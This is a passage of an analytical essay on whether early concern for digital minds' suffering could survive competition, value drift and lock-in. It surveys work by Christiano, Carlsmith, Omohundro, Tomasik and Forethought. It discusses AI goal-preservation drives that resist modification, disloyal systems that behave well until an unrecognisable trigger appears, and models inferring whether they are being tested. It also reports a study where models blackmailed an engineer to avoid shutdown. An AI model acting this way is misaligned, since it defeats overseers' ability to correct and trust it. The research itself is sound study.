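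Garfinkel thinks the main force behind these changes was technology, which affects what sorts of society emerge and survive. He guesses that without technological and economic change, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC. One reader replied that vegetarianism has been far more common in India than in China for centuries, despite similar climates and crops in parts of both countries. Garfinkel accepts that cultural differences can be important and last more than a thousand years, but thinks technology has mattered more over longer periods. The Indian example suggests that concern for animals can survive centuries of contact with societies that lack it. But a competitive handicap of 0.01 per cent would be too small to notice over centuries and could still eliminate that concern over a million years.

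In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson argues that the arguments for expecting AI systems to embody little of value would apply equally to any descendants whom selection or training had changed. Garfinkel disagrees in part, because human biology strongly biases people towards certain values and AI systems need not share those biases. If Garfinkel is right, competition among AI systems could change values more than competition among people ever has.

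In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. An evolutionary future isn't necessarily bad, and the term excludes competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections. Assadi's main example is agriculture. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when growing populations led them to fight hunter-gatherers for territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers migrated, died or took up farming themselves. Competition can evidently spread a way of life that leaves people worse off, since early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers.

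Assadi describes two ways this could happen again. If technology eventually stops advancing, one set of practices may stay advantageous, and therefore dominant, indefinitely. Alternatively, competition may change what the leading actors want before anyone stops it. A later authority could then end the competition and choose deliberately, but competition would already have altered the values guiding its choice.

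Competition may be more likely to erase early values than it seems today. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, and they survive even though Assadi thinks this puts them at a competitive disadvantage. But incomes are currently far above subsistence, and rising population could remove that surplus if growth hits physical limits. Technology is also now changing too fast for selection to finish sorting out which institutions suit one level of technology before the next arrives.

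Assadi names three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government that bans advantageous but unwanted practices, strong coordination among several powers, or a defensive advantage so great that local authorities can ignore their rivals. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, it is at least as likely as all three being absent. Using invented figures, suppose there is a 60 per cent chance of no world government, a 50 per cent chance of no strong coordination given that, and a 40 per cent chance of no defensive advantage given both. The minimum is then 12 per cent. To get below 1 per cent, each figure would have to be about 20 per cent, or one of them very small. Assadi doesn't defend any particular estimate, but the calculation shows how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility. Even a successful attempt to stop competition might increase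 other risks.

### Do values and competition decouple?

If, past some point, an agent's ultimate values no longer affect how fast it gains resources, s in the formula falls to zero and the mix of values stays roughly as it was at that point. Early influence on the mix would then last. If values continue to affect how fast agents gain resources, s stays above zero for most values and the mix keeps changing.

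The main argument for decoupling comes from Paul Christiano's *Why might the future be good?* (2013). Christiano compares an agent that wants to fill the universe with happy people to one that wants to fill it with copies of itself. The altruist would be foolish to start by making people happy while its rival expanded unchecked. Both agents have the same reasons to survive, acquire resources and defend them. The altruist can therefore do what its rival does, or join with others to stop the rival's expansion, and later spend its share on what it values. Selection then favors neither agent, because the two behave alike while they compete.

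Evolution so far hasn't looked much like this, and Christiano offers two explanations. First, animals rarely plan backwards from distant goals, so evolution could make them multiply only by giving them immediate drives. Second, parents can't reliably pass on their values, because each child is a "very lossy" copy. Even a charitable foundation has to hire new staff, whose values slowly pull the foundation's back towards those of the general population. Machines that planned far ahead and could choose their successors' values would have neither limitation.

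Selection among such agents would favour patience. Patient investors earn higher returns and accumulate more of the wealth, and people who care about the government a century from now will use their political influence to shape it rather than to win today. Christiano concludes that the most influential people in a thousand years would be those who care today about what happens then.

That would protect concern for suffering only if it took the form of a long-term goal, and it would also protect a sadist's long-term goals. Christiano therefore needs a separate claim about what people's long-term preferences are, and guesses that a bargained mixture of them would be perhaps ten times worse than Christiano's own values, but probably not a thousand times worse. This guess rests on informal evidence that people seem to reason in more socially praiseworthy ways about the far future, and that their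 concern tends to widen once they have met their basic needs.

A commenter pointed out that the essay assumes people will build far-sighted systems with stable values before much more evolution takes place, that these systems will be altruistic, and that they can survive among less stable competitors. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, and put the chance that people would handle this at above 50 per cent but below 90. The commenter added that stable systems might be too inefficient to survive competition, even if one could survive on its own. Any system that kept its values fixed would have this handicap, whatever those values were.

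The online piece *Shouldn't we expect that ultimately the only thing selected for is mostly caring about long run power?* suggests that values and competitiveness might decouple in stages. An agent can compete well because its values happen to favour growth, or because it is patient and strategic enough to pursue growth whatever it values. Either can make up for a lack of the other. If the earliest advanced AI systems are as short-sighted and inconsistent as people, selection will act mostly on their values at first and on their strategic skill later. A concern for suffering built into early systems would then be most at risk near the start, and each additional generation of short-sighted systems would prolong that risk.

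Crawford is sceptical of every step in Christiano's argument. First, patience is not confined to people with good values, since religious and political fanatics also care intensely about the future, and some of them may spread faster than altruists. Crawford models altruists who start with 1 per cent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, fanatics who start with 0.2 per cent and spread at 1.8, and a remainder with short-term aims who spread at 1. The altruists' share rises at first because they outpace the majority, so an observer who saw only this early period would think they were winning. But the fanatics overtake them after about five steps. The altruists peak at just over 20 per cent a few steps later, when the fanatics already make up about half the population, and are back to about 1 per cent after 20 steps.

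Crawford admits that a fanatical group is unlikely to spread faster than altruists indefinitely. Altruism has broad appeal in peaceful times, and altruists may be better at reasoning and compromising. But fanatical movements have grown quickly in frightened and unstable societies, and their members are more willing to seize power and silence opponents. The model's growth rates are also invented, so it shows only that early success need not last.

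Altruists might even lose to people who don't care about the future. Crawford argues that careful altruists hesitate before drastic, irreversible acts because they know how much is at stake, how little they can predict and how likely they are to revise their values. Someone with short-term aims, by contrast, may reshape an institution for personal advantage and alter the next century without meaning to. Christiano's altruist can copy a rival's strategy only if the altruist is willing to take the same risks.

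### When good values carry a cost

Joe Carlsmith, in the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, separates two problems that discussions of competition often merge. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off than they had to be. For example, two civilisations might waste much of a galaxy's resources racing to claim it, though both would rather go slowly. They therefore have a reason to make an agreement, and better technology may help them keep it. In the second, harder problem, what an agent values puts it at a disadvantage, and its rival has no wish to stop.

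The strategy-stealing assumption is that good agents can copy any rival's methods. Carlsmith's main counterexample is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose burning a galaxy lets an agent reach the next one 1 per cent faster. A locust would always accept that trade, but an agent that wanted to use the galaxy for anything else, even making paperclips, would refuse it. Copying the locust would destroy what the other agent was competing for, and the locust has no reason to agree to slow down.

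Whether such a trade exists depends on the physics of space travel and on how easily settlers can defend what they hold. One commenter on the talk gave an 80 per cent chance that defence would be much easier than attack, and so put the expected loss from unrestrained locusts at around 20 per cent of the future's value. Carlsmith lists more familiar disadvantages as well:

- An agent may refuse to lie, cheat or steal when its rivals are willing to.
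- The most competitive strategy may itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny.
- Good agents may have to protect frail biological people, which gives their enemies a target.
- Agents who care what their successors value have to spend resources on checking them, while less careful rivals save the expense.
- A rival may gain speed by never stopping to consider the suffering it causes.

Several of these bear directly on suffering, and they reveal a problem with the advice to gather resources first and do good later. An agent that wants paperclips loses little by making them at the end, but one that wants to prevent suffering cannot go back and prevent what happened during the competition. Suppose it spends 0.5 per cent of its resources each year on protecting digital minds, and its annual growth falls by 0.5 percentage points as a result. Starting with half the world's resources, it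 drops below a 1 per cent share in about 920 years. If it spends nothing, it keeps its share, but the minds go unprotected in the meantime. Waiting makes sense if the competition will end and most of the suffering at stake comes afterwards. If the competition never ends, the agent can never spend freely without losing some of its share.

Locust-like values could also appear without anyone designing them. Carlsmith suggests that an agent that starts to value power or growth for its own sake may gain a slight advantage, so selection could keep pushing agents in that direction. The obvious remedy is to restrict competition, for example by banning the creation of agents with such values or by limiting reproduction, armaments or the settlement of space. Carlsmith fears that these controls could lead to totalitarian rule and an end to learning and experiment, but still thinks the best futures would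 need a good deal of restriction. Competition may also have helped people reason. A comment on the post *Decoupling deliberation from competition* argues that Enlightenment standards of argument spread largely through conquest or the wish to avoid it, and that societies may lose these standards without that pressure. Restrictions might therefore preserve a rule about digital minds while making people worse at noticing its flaws.

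### The values that competition produces

In a December 2025 keynote, Beren Millidge accepts that many AI systems may compete fiercely but doubts that this would erase everything people recognise as a value. He cites plankton, which compete intensely in an ocean with few separate niches, yet no single species has replaced the rest. Under frequency-dependent selection, when one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Limited energy also forces organisms to specialise, and each new species creates openings for others.

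Competition also produced human beings and their affection, curiosity and anger. A group that cooperates can defeat individuals who fight one another, so selection favours dispositions to hold the group together and punish cheats. This part of the argument has wide support. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* reports that natural selection often best explains patterns of cooperation and retribution in animals, and Oliver Scott Curry (2004) argues in *Morality as Natural History* that evolutionary theory leads us to expect altruism in some circumstances. Millidge treats more abstract ideals, such as justice and liberalism, as later inventions that help large societies cooperate, and thinks a society of AI systems might invent something similar.

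On Millidge's account, cooperative values evolve among agents of roughly equal power who can gain from trade, meet repeatedly, remember one another's conduct and communicate well. Defection must be possible, because otherwise the agents would not need norms against it. They must also be unable to calculate the best moment to betray one another, so that they rely on simple rules such as "do not steal".

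AI systems might meet some of these conditions better than people do, since they could have longer memories, share their internal states directly and inspect one another's code. Other conditions might fail if one system became stronger than all the others combined, if separate systems merged, or if some could work out exactly when betrayal would benefit them. Millidge leaves these possibilities open. Commenters on the keynote objected that an AI system able to run a copy of itself on every new chip needs partners less than any animal does, and that AI systems could show trust and affection towards one another but not towards humans or machines that can feel.

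Even if competition preserves a variety of values, early influence over them may fade. Suppose agents who protect digital minds gain on their rivals whenever they hold less than 40 per cent of resources, and lose ground whenever they hold more. Their share would then settle at 40 per cent from almost any starting point. Concern for suffering would survive indefinitely, but an early campaign that doubled their initial share would eventually make no difference.

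Early influence matters much more under the reverse pattern. Suppose protecting digital minds is an advantage only when enough others do it too, perhaps because protectors refuse to trade with anyone who does not. If protectors gain ground above a 40 per cent share and decline below it, an early push that raised their share from 35 to 45 per cent would change the long-run outcome from no protectors to only protectors, and competition would preserve the result. Hanson allows that there may be many such stable points, including some where maximising reproduction also serves other values, but expects the conditions that sustain them to be hard to maintain. A world of only protectors would still be safe from small groups of defectors if the threshold rose to 60 per cent, but a new technology that made distress very profitable could remove the threshold altogether, so that protectors would decline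 whatever their share.

### What selection would do to suffering

Whether competition selects for or against concern for suffering depends on how that concern affects competitors' success. If the cheapest way to get work done involves minds in distress, competitors who refuse to use them are at a disadvantage. Indifference is the likely result wherever the victims cannot retaliate, trade or leave, because sparing them brings no offsetting advantage.

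Cruelty for its own sake is also a competitive disadvantage. A sadist who uses 1 per cent of their resources each year to torment others, and so grows more slowly, loses ground to competitors at the same rate as an altruist who uses 1 per cent to help others. Carlsmith remarks that sadists are not necessarily competitive. But if patient altruists can wait until the competition is over, so can patient sadists. Cruelty that serves a purpose is more worrying, because selection could reward it. Millidge describes anger and envy as mechanisms for punishing those who break the rules. Among powerful agents, a credible threat of terrible punishment might control rivals effectively.

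Cooperation reduces harm between agents who need one another. Assadi has since argued, on AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), that people should give AI systems property rights. AIs that relied on the same property system as humans would then have a reason not to kill or rob them, because doing so would undermine a system the AIs valued highly. This would give owners some protection even from agents who don't care about their welfare. But property rights would do little for a digital mind that owned nothing, and might make matters worse for one that was somebody's property. Carlsmith raises the same doubt about the hope that competition rewards kindness, since people are often not nice to the weak.

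Selection could also change how much the workers themselves suffer. Assadi suggests that digital minds under competitive pressure might evolve greater concentration, more joy in their work or more fear of doing it badly. Any of these could raise output, and selection would not favor joy over fear if both worked equally well. Christiano finds it implausible that any law of nature makes productive minds happy, and imagines a world full of minds that crave survival but feel no joy. Nick Bostrom, whom Assadi cites, raises the more extreme possibility that digital minds might lose consciousness altogether if it doesn't help them compete. Such a world would contain no suffering, but also nothing most people would call a good life.

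Carlsmith is less sure that consciousness would disappear. Any agent intelligent enough to build spacecraft and model itself might be conscious, and if so, even a world of locusts would be full of experience. Carlsmith thinks such a world could be very bad, but it might also resemble wild nature today, and people disagree about how good or bad that is. Nobody knows whether effective learning requires anything like pain. Animals are a worrying precedent because pain and hunger evolved to steer their behaviour, but engineers can try designs that evolution could not reach.

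If early researchers found designs that worked just as well without distress, obeying a rule against distress would put its supporters at almost no disadvantage, and they would lose ground far more slowly. If the humane designs were cheaper, competition would spread them without a rule. But then rivals would probably have found them anyway, and the early researchers would have made a difference only while they were ahead.

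## Can values be copied for millions of years without drifting?

Digital storage could very probably keep an exact record of a value for millions of years. It is much less certain that an AI system would keep acting on that record as its makers intended. Even without rivals, a single AI system, or a lineage in which each system builds the next, would have to repair itself, learn about a changing world and design successors. Any of these could alter its values.

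### Why agents protect their goals

The case for early influence relies partly on AI systems wanting to keep their initial goals. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function scores each possible outcome, and an agent with one chooses the action with the highest expected score. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, quotes Omohundro's example of a book-loving agent whose utility function an arsonist wants to change so that the agent will enjoy burning books. The agent can foresee that its altered self would destroy the books it now wants to preserve, so it will go to great lengths to prevent the change.

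The argument applies to any goal. A system that wanted to spare digital minds from distress would resist being edited to be indifferent, just as an indifferent system would resist being edited to care.

Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He accepts that some exceptional systems will want to change their own utility functions. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes criminal systems that agree to add law-abiding terms to their utility functions to avoid incarceration. Such a system gives up part of its goal because it would otherwise lose the freedom to pursue any of it, a choice that a system with no rivals would rarely face.

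The same essay argues that agents will copy themselves and spread the copies out, so that losing any one matters less. But each copy will still want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. So even an agent that can copy itself has some reason to worry that its copies' values will drift.

Wanting to keep a goal doesn't guarantee success. Tomasik points out that people already try to bind their future selves and successors with marriage vows, company bylaws and mission statements. These often fail, partly because people can't copy themselves exactly or return their brains to an earlier state, whereas digital minds could do both. Tomasik also compares goal preservation to a hole on a golf course. A ball that rolls at random for long enough may drop in, and it will then stay there until something knocks it out.

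The comparison gives some reason to expect that values will stabilise eventually, but not that they will be values anyone holds today. If a civilisation had a one in a thousand chance each century of finding a lasting way to preserve its goals, the average wait would be 100,000 years. It would then preserve whatever values it had drifted into by then.

### Why preservation may be hard

Omohundro's argument fits an agent with one explicit utility function, but future AI may not have one. Tomasik thinks it could be a society of interacting parts, each pursuing its own aims, with no overall goal that anyone could isolate and protect. Human brains resemble this, since they contain competing impulses that grow stronger and weaker. In such a system, the treatment of digital minds might depend on purchasing programs, inspectors and the people or machines who settle disputes. A change in any of these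 could alter how the minds fared even if the rule for treating them stayed the same.

A central authority might force every part to adopt the same values. Tomasik notes that totalitarian societies tried something like this with moderate but short-lived success, and that it could work better in a digital society, where the authority could edit rebellious impulses out of an agent's code.

Easy editing is also a source of drift. Human brains have similar designs that change slowly, which Tomasik thinks partly explains why some values recur across cultures. Programmers can transform a computer's goals and architecture far more quickly. The arrival of AGI might therefore speed up drift unless somebody works hard to prevent it.

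Self-improvement adds a further risk because every modification is another chance for something to go wrong. Tomasik quotes an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, about an AI that makes a billion changes to itself in sequence. If each change carries its own independent chance of failure, the AI is effectively certain to fail at some point. Let p be the chance that one modification corrupts the goal. The chance that the goal survives n modifications is

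(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

If each modification has a one in a million chance of losing the goal, the goal has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million modifications and a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving ten million. Its chance of surviving a billion is roughly one in 10⁴³⁴. For a 99 per cent chance of surviving a billion, the chance of loss per modification would have to be about one in a hundred billion.

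Yudkowsky argues that an AI should prove each change correct before making it. Tomasik doubts that this is feasible, since the most plausible path to AGI is through learned systems that people often can't interpret. Systems that can learn more freely may also be harder to prove things about. And a system that improves itself has to approve a successor more intelligent than it is, a problem that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call "Vingean reflection".

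The calculation assumes that p never falls and that nobody repairs failures. If p started at one in a million and halved with every modification, the total risk would never exceed two in a million. Repair could help just as much. If p stayed at one in a million but an independent checker examined each modification and missed only one bad change in a million, the chance of a bad change getting through would be one in a trillion per modification, or about 0.1 per cent over a billion modifications. The argument that values can last depends mostly on such checks being possible and their errors being kept independent.

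Tomasik also has a more general reason to expect drift. He imagines a small mammal 50 million years ago that notices its ancestors' tails getting longer and predicts that the trend will continue indefinitely. The recent widening of human moral concern may be just as temporary. It would be surprising if, of all the forms of life that have existed on Earth, people of the 21st century were the ones whose values survived for billions of years. This is a good reason to start with a low probability that our values will last. But no earlier animal could store an exact copy of its preferences, so the evidence about digital storage could raise that probability considerably.

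### How majority voting protects a record

In the Forethought paper *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman separate preserving information from executing intentions. They think they have a solid case that the first can be done. Writing preserves only a little of what its writers thought. For example, nobody can now determine what the Bible's writers would have said about dilemmas that new technology has created. A future institution could instead store a whole mind, such as an emulation of a human brain, or an AI that had learned a rule's purpose and discussed many borderline cases with the people who wrote the rule. Later generations could then question that mind.

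Keeping such a mind intact means protecting a very long string of bits. The simplest method is to store several copies of each bit and compare them at regular intervals. At each check, a computer accepts the value that most copies hold and resets the others to match. Let p now stand for the chance that a copy has flipped since the last check. With an odd number of copies n, the vote goes wrong only if at least k = (n + 1) / 2 of them have flipped. When p is small and the flips are independent, the probability of this is approximately

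C(n, k) × pᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n.

Suppose p is one in a million, the mind takes up 10¹⁵ bits (125 terabytes), and there are 10¹² checks. At one check a day, these would take 2.7 billion years. The computers hold 10²⁷ votes in total.

| Copies of each bit | Flips needed for a wrong vote | Chance that one vote goes wrong | Expected wrong votes in total |
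|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 10²¹ |
| 3 | 2 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 9 | 5 | 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.13 |
| 11 | 6 | 4.6 × 10⁻³⁴ | 0.0000005 |

With three copies, the vote on each bit goes wrong about three times on average, so almost half the bits end up with the wrong value and the record is close to random noise. With nine copies, the chance of even one wrong vote in the whole period is about 12 per cent. With eleven, it is about one in two million.

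More efficient methods exist. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the noisy-channel theorem from information theory, which shows that, under certain assumptions, sufficiently long messages can have an arbitrarily low error rate with a fixed multiple of extra storage. Computers can protect calculations in a similar way by running each step on several machines and passing on the most common answer. The number of machines needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of 10¹⁸ steps needs about twice as many machines as one of 10⁹. These methods require information in discrete units, which almost all current AI systems use.

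The results in the table depend on the copies failing independently. Suppose there is a one in a trillion chance, at each check, of an event that corrupts or destroys every copy at once, such as a faulty software update or a meteor hitting the building that holds them all. Over 10¹² checks, the chance of at least one such event is 63 per cent, whether there are three copies, eleven or a thousand. Reducing it to 1 per cent would mean making these events a hundred times rarer.

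Storing copies across the Earth, and later across space, would protect them against local accidents. Different hardware, separately written software and staggered updates would help against faults that spread through a network. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that an event large enough to damage many bits at once is usually noticeable, so somebody can replace the damaged copy from the others. They conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy a well-kept record. Deliberate action is harder to guard against, because whoever has the authority to repair every copy may also be able to alter them all.

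Limited resources are unlikely to prevent an advanced civilisation from copying values accurately. Storing eleven copies of a few crucial minds would use a negligible share of its memory. Protecting every calculation to the same standard could take a lot of computing capacity, and some civilisations might accept a little more risk to free up some of it.

### Reloading the original

Error correction ensures that a computer runs a program correctly, but an AI system that learns can change its values even when its program runs correctly. If its goals are stored in a separate file, it can learn without changing them, and redundant storage solves most of the problem. Human values seem to be spread across many heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, so new experiences can shift them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the same may be true of AGI. Their proposals are meant to work even if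 no one can separate a system's goals from the rest of its cognition.

The institution would store the complete original system as well as any written statement of its values. When it faced an unfamiliar or important decision, it would start a fresh copy and ask for a judgement. This copy would have had no chance to drift, and would need to learn only the facts relevant to the case. To reduce the influence of any one briefing, the institution could start many copies, give them the evidence in different orders and let them discuss the answer.

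Most of the daily work would go to other systems. The institution could reset those with short tasks to a well-tested state after each one. A system that needed long experience, such as a research engineer, would work under supervisors who had spent much less time on the subject. They would have to approve each new design, and even if they didn't know which was best, they could still block a catastrophic one. If drift were effectively random, the institution could also ask many systems with slightly different histories the same question and adopt the majority view.

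Values can drift much less over a long lineage if the original remains available to check later generations. Suppose each generation compares its successor only with itself and tolerates small differences. If each difference is a random step one unit long, the values of the millionth generation will typically be about 1,000 units from where they began. If the steps all go the same way, the distance will be a million units. If the original instead inspects every generation directly, the number of generations no longer matters, provided the original can recognise differences.

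That proviso takes us back to the difficulty of judging a more intelligent successor. Tomasik argues that human overseers would struggle to form sensible opinions about a galaxy-wide network of fast digital minds that knew far more science and philosophy than they did. An original AI from the 21st century might have much the same difficulty. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest increasing capability in small steps and giving many slightly weaker systems plenty of computing time to check each stronger one. They also think human-level AI is enough for extreme stability, so an institution could decline to build stronger systems at all.

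They also recommend separating the task of interpreting a value from the task of following it. If every AI in the institution held its own version of a complicated value, the versions might diverge. The institution could instead appoint a small group of judges to interpret the value and have everyone else try to do what the judges would want. An inspector would then only need to check that a system roughly understood the judges and meant to follow them, and a system that was unsure could ask. A fault in the judges would affect everyone, so they suggest having several sources of interpretation that settle their disagreements before issuing an answer.

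Testing can also fail, because a disloyal system might behave perfectly until it received an input that it could easily recognise but testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. The paper proposes supervising the system closely whenever something unprecedented appears, and inspecting its internal computations for signs that it is trying to work out whether it is being tested.

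These methods could cause suffering. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that resetting minds and subjecting them to some kinds of tests would raise severe ethical problems if the minds were human, and that AI systems may also matter morally. They think it may be possible to design AI systems that such treatment wouldn't harm. Without such designs, an institution that ran thousands of copies of a judge through simulated crises, to check that it still opposed distress, might break the rule about digital minds that the tests were meant to protect.

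### When the rule meets a new case

An exact copy of a rule doesn't settle what the rule means. The people who wrote the rule about distressed digital minds may have pictured a single program with something like pain. A million years later, engineers might build a mind whose parts run on separate planets, one that lasts a thousandth of a second, or one whose states resemble distress in some respects and intense concentration in others. Judges with a perfect copy of the rule could still have no clear answer about whether it applies to these minds.

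Even the concepts in the rule may change as a system learns. Most goals refer to things the system knows about, such as minds, copies or harm. If its understanding of those things changes, the effect on the goal is hard to predict. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider this case especially difficult, and ask what should count as drift when the world has changed and a system has merely responded to new information.

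They give three signs of drift, each with a way to look for it:

- The new judgement plainly contradicts what the original said. Any sensible reader could notice this.
- A short but faithful summary of the new judgement would convince a less informed version of the system that its successor had broken a rule it never wanted broken. The institution could assign other AI systems to search for such summaries.
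- The judgement depends on something that the system itself considers irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments. Running many copies with different briefings would reveal this.

These tests are good at detecting disagreement but much worse at detecting an error that every copy shares. Suppose the original judges recognise distress partly by a pattern of activity that accompanied it in early digital minds. An engineer later designs a mind that suffers without showing the pattern, and offers a persuasive argument that it feels nothing. The argument works because of a flaw in how the judges reason, so fresh copies accept it too, whatever order they hear it in, and all eleven vote for the wrong answer. This resembles the faulty software update, except that the fault was present from the start, so comparing the copies with the original can't expose it.

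This could happen without malice. If minds that suffer undetectably take fewer resources to run, a system searching for efficient designs may find them without looking for a loophole. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an AI guarding against weapons of mass destruction need not judge every borderline case as its creators would have, as long as it stops all the egregious ones. That is less reassuring for digital minds, because designers who choose whichever permitted mind uses the fewest resources could make a borderline case the most common kind of mind in existence.

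An institution that feared such arguments could refuse to engage with them. If fresh copies kept disagreeing, or if supervisors kept concluding that new information had corrupted whoever studied it, the institution could choose an option that was less than ideal but clearly not catastrophic. It could then train weak AI systems to recognise the troublesome material and keep it away from other systems. It could also halt philosophical progress altogether, which would let even incoherent values persist. At the extreme, it could halt technological progress too, so that no unfamiliar cases arose.

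This would probably stop most drift, but the downsides could be enormous. Technology often raises philosophical questions, as the strange digital minds described above do, so it would be hard to stop philosophical inquiry while continuing technological research. A civilisation that stopped thinking about distress would also keep its early mistakes about it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman know of no credible objection to total stability, but they also have no argument that rules out every possible source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They are most confident about a civilisation that lasts millions of years on Earth, because it could stagnate. They are less sure about billions or trillions of years, which would require space travel and might involve meeting aliens.

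### Can training set an AI's values at all?

All of this assumes that somebody can give an AI system the intended values in the first place. *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that this problem will be solved given enough time and effort, partly because an institution with no serious rivals could use slow and inefficient methods. It doesn't claim that developers will find a solution before they deploy AGI widely.

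Some recent evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to train older Claude models not to behave badly in fictional dilemmas, where they sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team measured success with three kinds of scenario, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

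The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a similar temptation and resisted it, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1 per cent.

The researchers then wrote conversations that were less like the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These produced the same improvement as the largest set of temptation examples, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. They also led to better results on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of the character and values it wants Claude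 to have. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

In another experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Few of these texts resembled the test scenarios, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. To check whether the effect would last, the team then trained four versions of a smaller model, three of them already trained on the constitution, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. Those three kept their advantage.

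This experiment is the closest the study comes to testing long-run stability, and the result is encouraging, though limited. Developers can influence how a model behaves in situations its training didn't cover, and later training needn't erase the effect. But the later training rewarded harmless behaviour, so it favoured the same values it might otherwise have weakened. The experiment doesn't show what would happen after a billion modifications, or after training that rewarded something else.

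A failure rate of 1 per cent is also ten thousand times higher than one in a million. Majority voting could in principle lower it enough. Eleven judges who each erred independently 1 per cent of the time would produce a wrong majority about once in two billion cases. But eleven copies of the same model have the same weaknesses, so they would tend to fail on the same cases.

Two other findings suggest that the training may not reach the whole system. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Trained models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and Kutasov and colleagues found that this gap remained even in the later Claude Opus 4.5. If an institution stored such a model as its judge, the model's judgements might depend on how the institution introduced it to the role.

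Automated research may speed up the search for better training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a separate benchmark, in long conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The success on larger models suggests that a fix can remain useful when a system's successor is more capable. But the agents trained each larger model afresh with the same recipe, rather than having one model pass its values on to the next. They could also measure their success with benchmarks, and nobody has a benchmark for whether a judge correctly understands distress in kinds of mind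 that don't exist yet.

A less optimistic assessment also comes from Anthropic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from May, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on scenarios close to the test did little for behaviour elsewhere. Lindsey's remark concerns present methods, so it doesn't show that later ones will fail, and it isn't about drift over time. But if a system behaves well only in familiar situations, perfect copying would preserve that defect, and the system could fail in the unfamiliar situations a very long future would bring, even without drifting.

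The same note is also relevant to whether the original could tell that a successor had drifted. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Supervisors who read only what a model writes may therefore miss more of its thinking as models improve. Lindsey's team is working on methods for inspecting a model's internal activity directly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman guessed in 2023 that an institution willing to spend resources on transparency could probably get it. Their scheme for checking successors depends more on that guess than on how many copies are stored.

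## Would a single world authority preserve early influence?

Even a value that is copied perfectly can lose influence to rivals who hold other values and grow faster. The usual reply is that a single authority may one day control the whole civilisation. Nobody could then outgrow it without its permission, and any commitment it had made about suffering could last as long as it did.

### What counts as a singleton?

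Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls such an authority a singleton and defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it would control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth wouldn't be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

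A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart. It doesn't need a ruler. Bostrom imagines a moral code whose followers must favour one another over everyone else. Once enough agents followed the code and could detect cheats, the remaining agents would gain by joining, and the code might become universal. A rule against distressed digital minds could spread in the same way if those who obeyed it refused to trade with those who didn't.

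Bostrom also counts as a singleton a world in which every advanced culture has come to hold the same basic values. That kind of singleton would not help preserve early influence, because doing so requires an authority whose commitments could easily have been different.

All singletons can solve global coordination problems. Bostrom's examples include arms races, a race to settle space that burns up resources everyone could have used, and evolution towards a way of life that nobody wants. A singleton could deal with the last by changing which traits succeed. If firms that refuse to run distressed minds start with half the economy but grow one percentage point a year more slowly than their competitors, taxing away one point of the competitors' growth would keep their share at half. Taxing away two points would raise it to over 99 per cent after 500 years. The authority could also ban running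 distressed minds.

### Why did earlier regimes fall?

Many emperors and dictators would presumably have liked to keep their societies unchanged forever. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, and MacAskill, in the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, both consider what stopped them and whether advanced AI would remove those obstacles. The obstacles they list overlap a good deal.

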